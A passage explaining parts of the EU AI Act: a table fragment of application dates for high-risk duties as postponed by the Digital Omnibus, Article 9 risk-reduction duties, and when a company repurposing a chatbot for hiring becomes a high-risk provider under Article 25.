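| Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
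| Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery | August 2, 2028 |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until they can judge it acceptable. This is closer to a safety case than to a certificate in the strict sense, such as a proof that no input produces a harmful output, which the Act doesn't require.

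Compliance by the model's provider also does not settle the status of a product built on the model. A company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose chatbot to ranking job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with all the duties that follow, even if it never changes the weights. If it later rewrites the system prompt, it may need a new conformity assessment, depending on whether the first assessment anticipated the change and whether the change affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.
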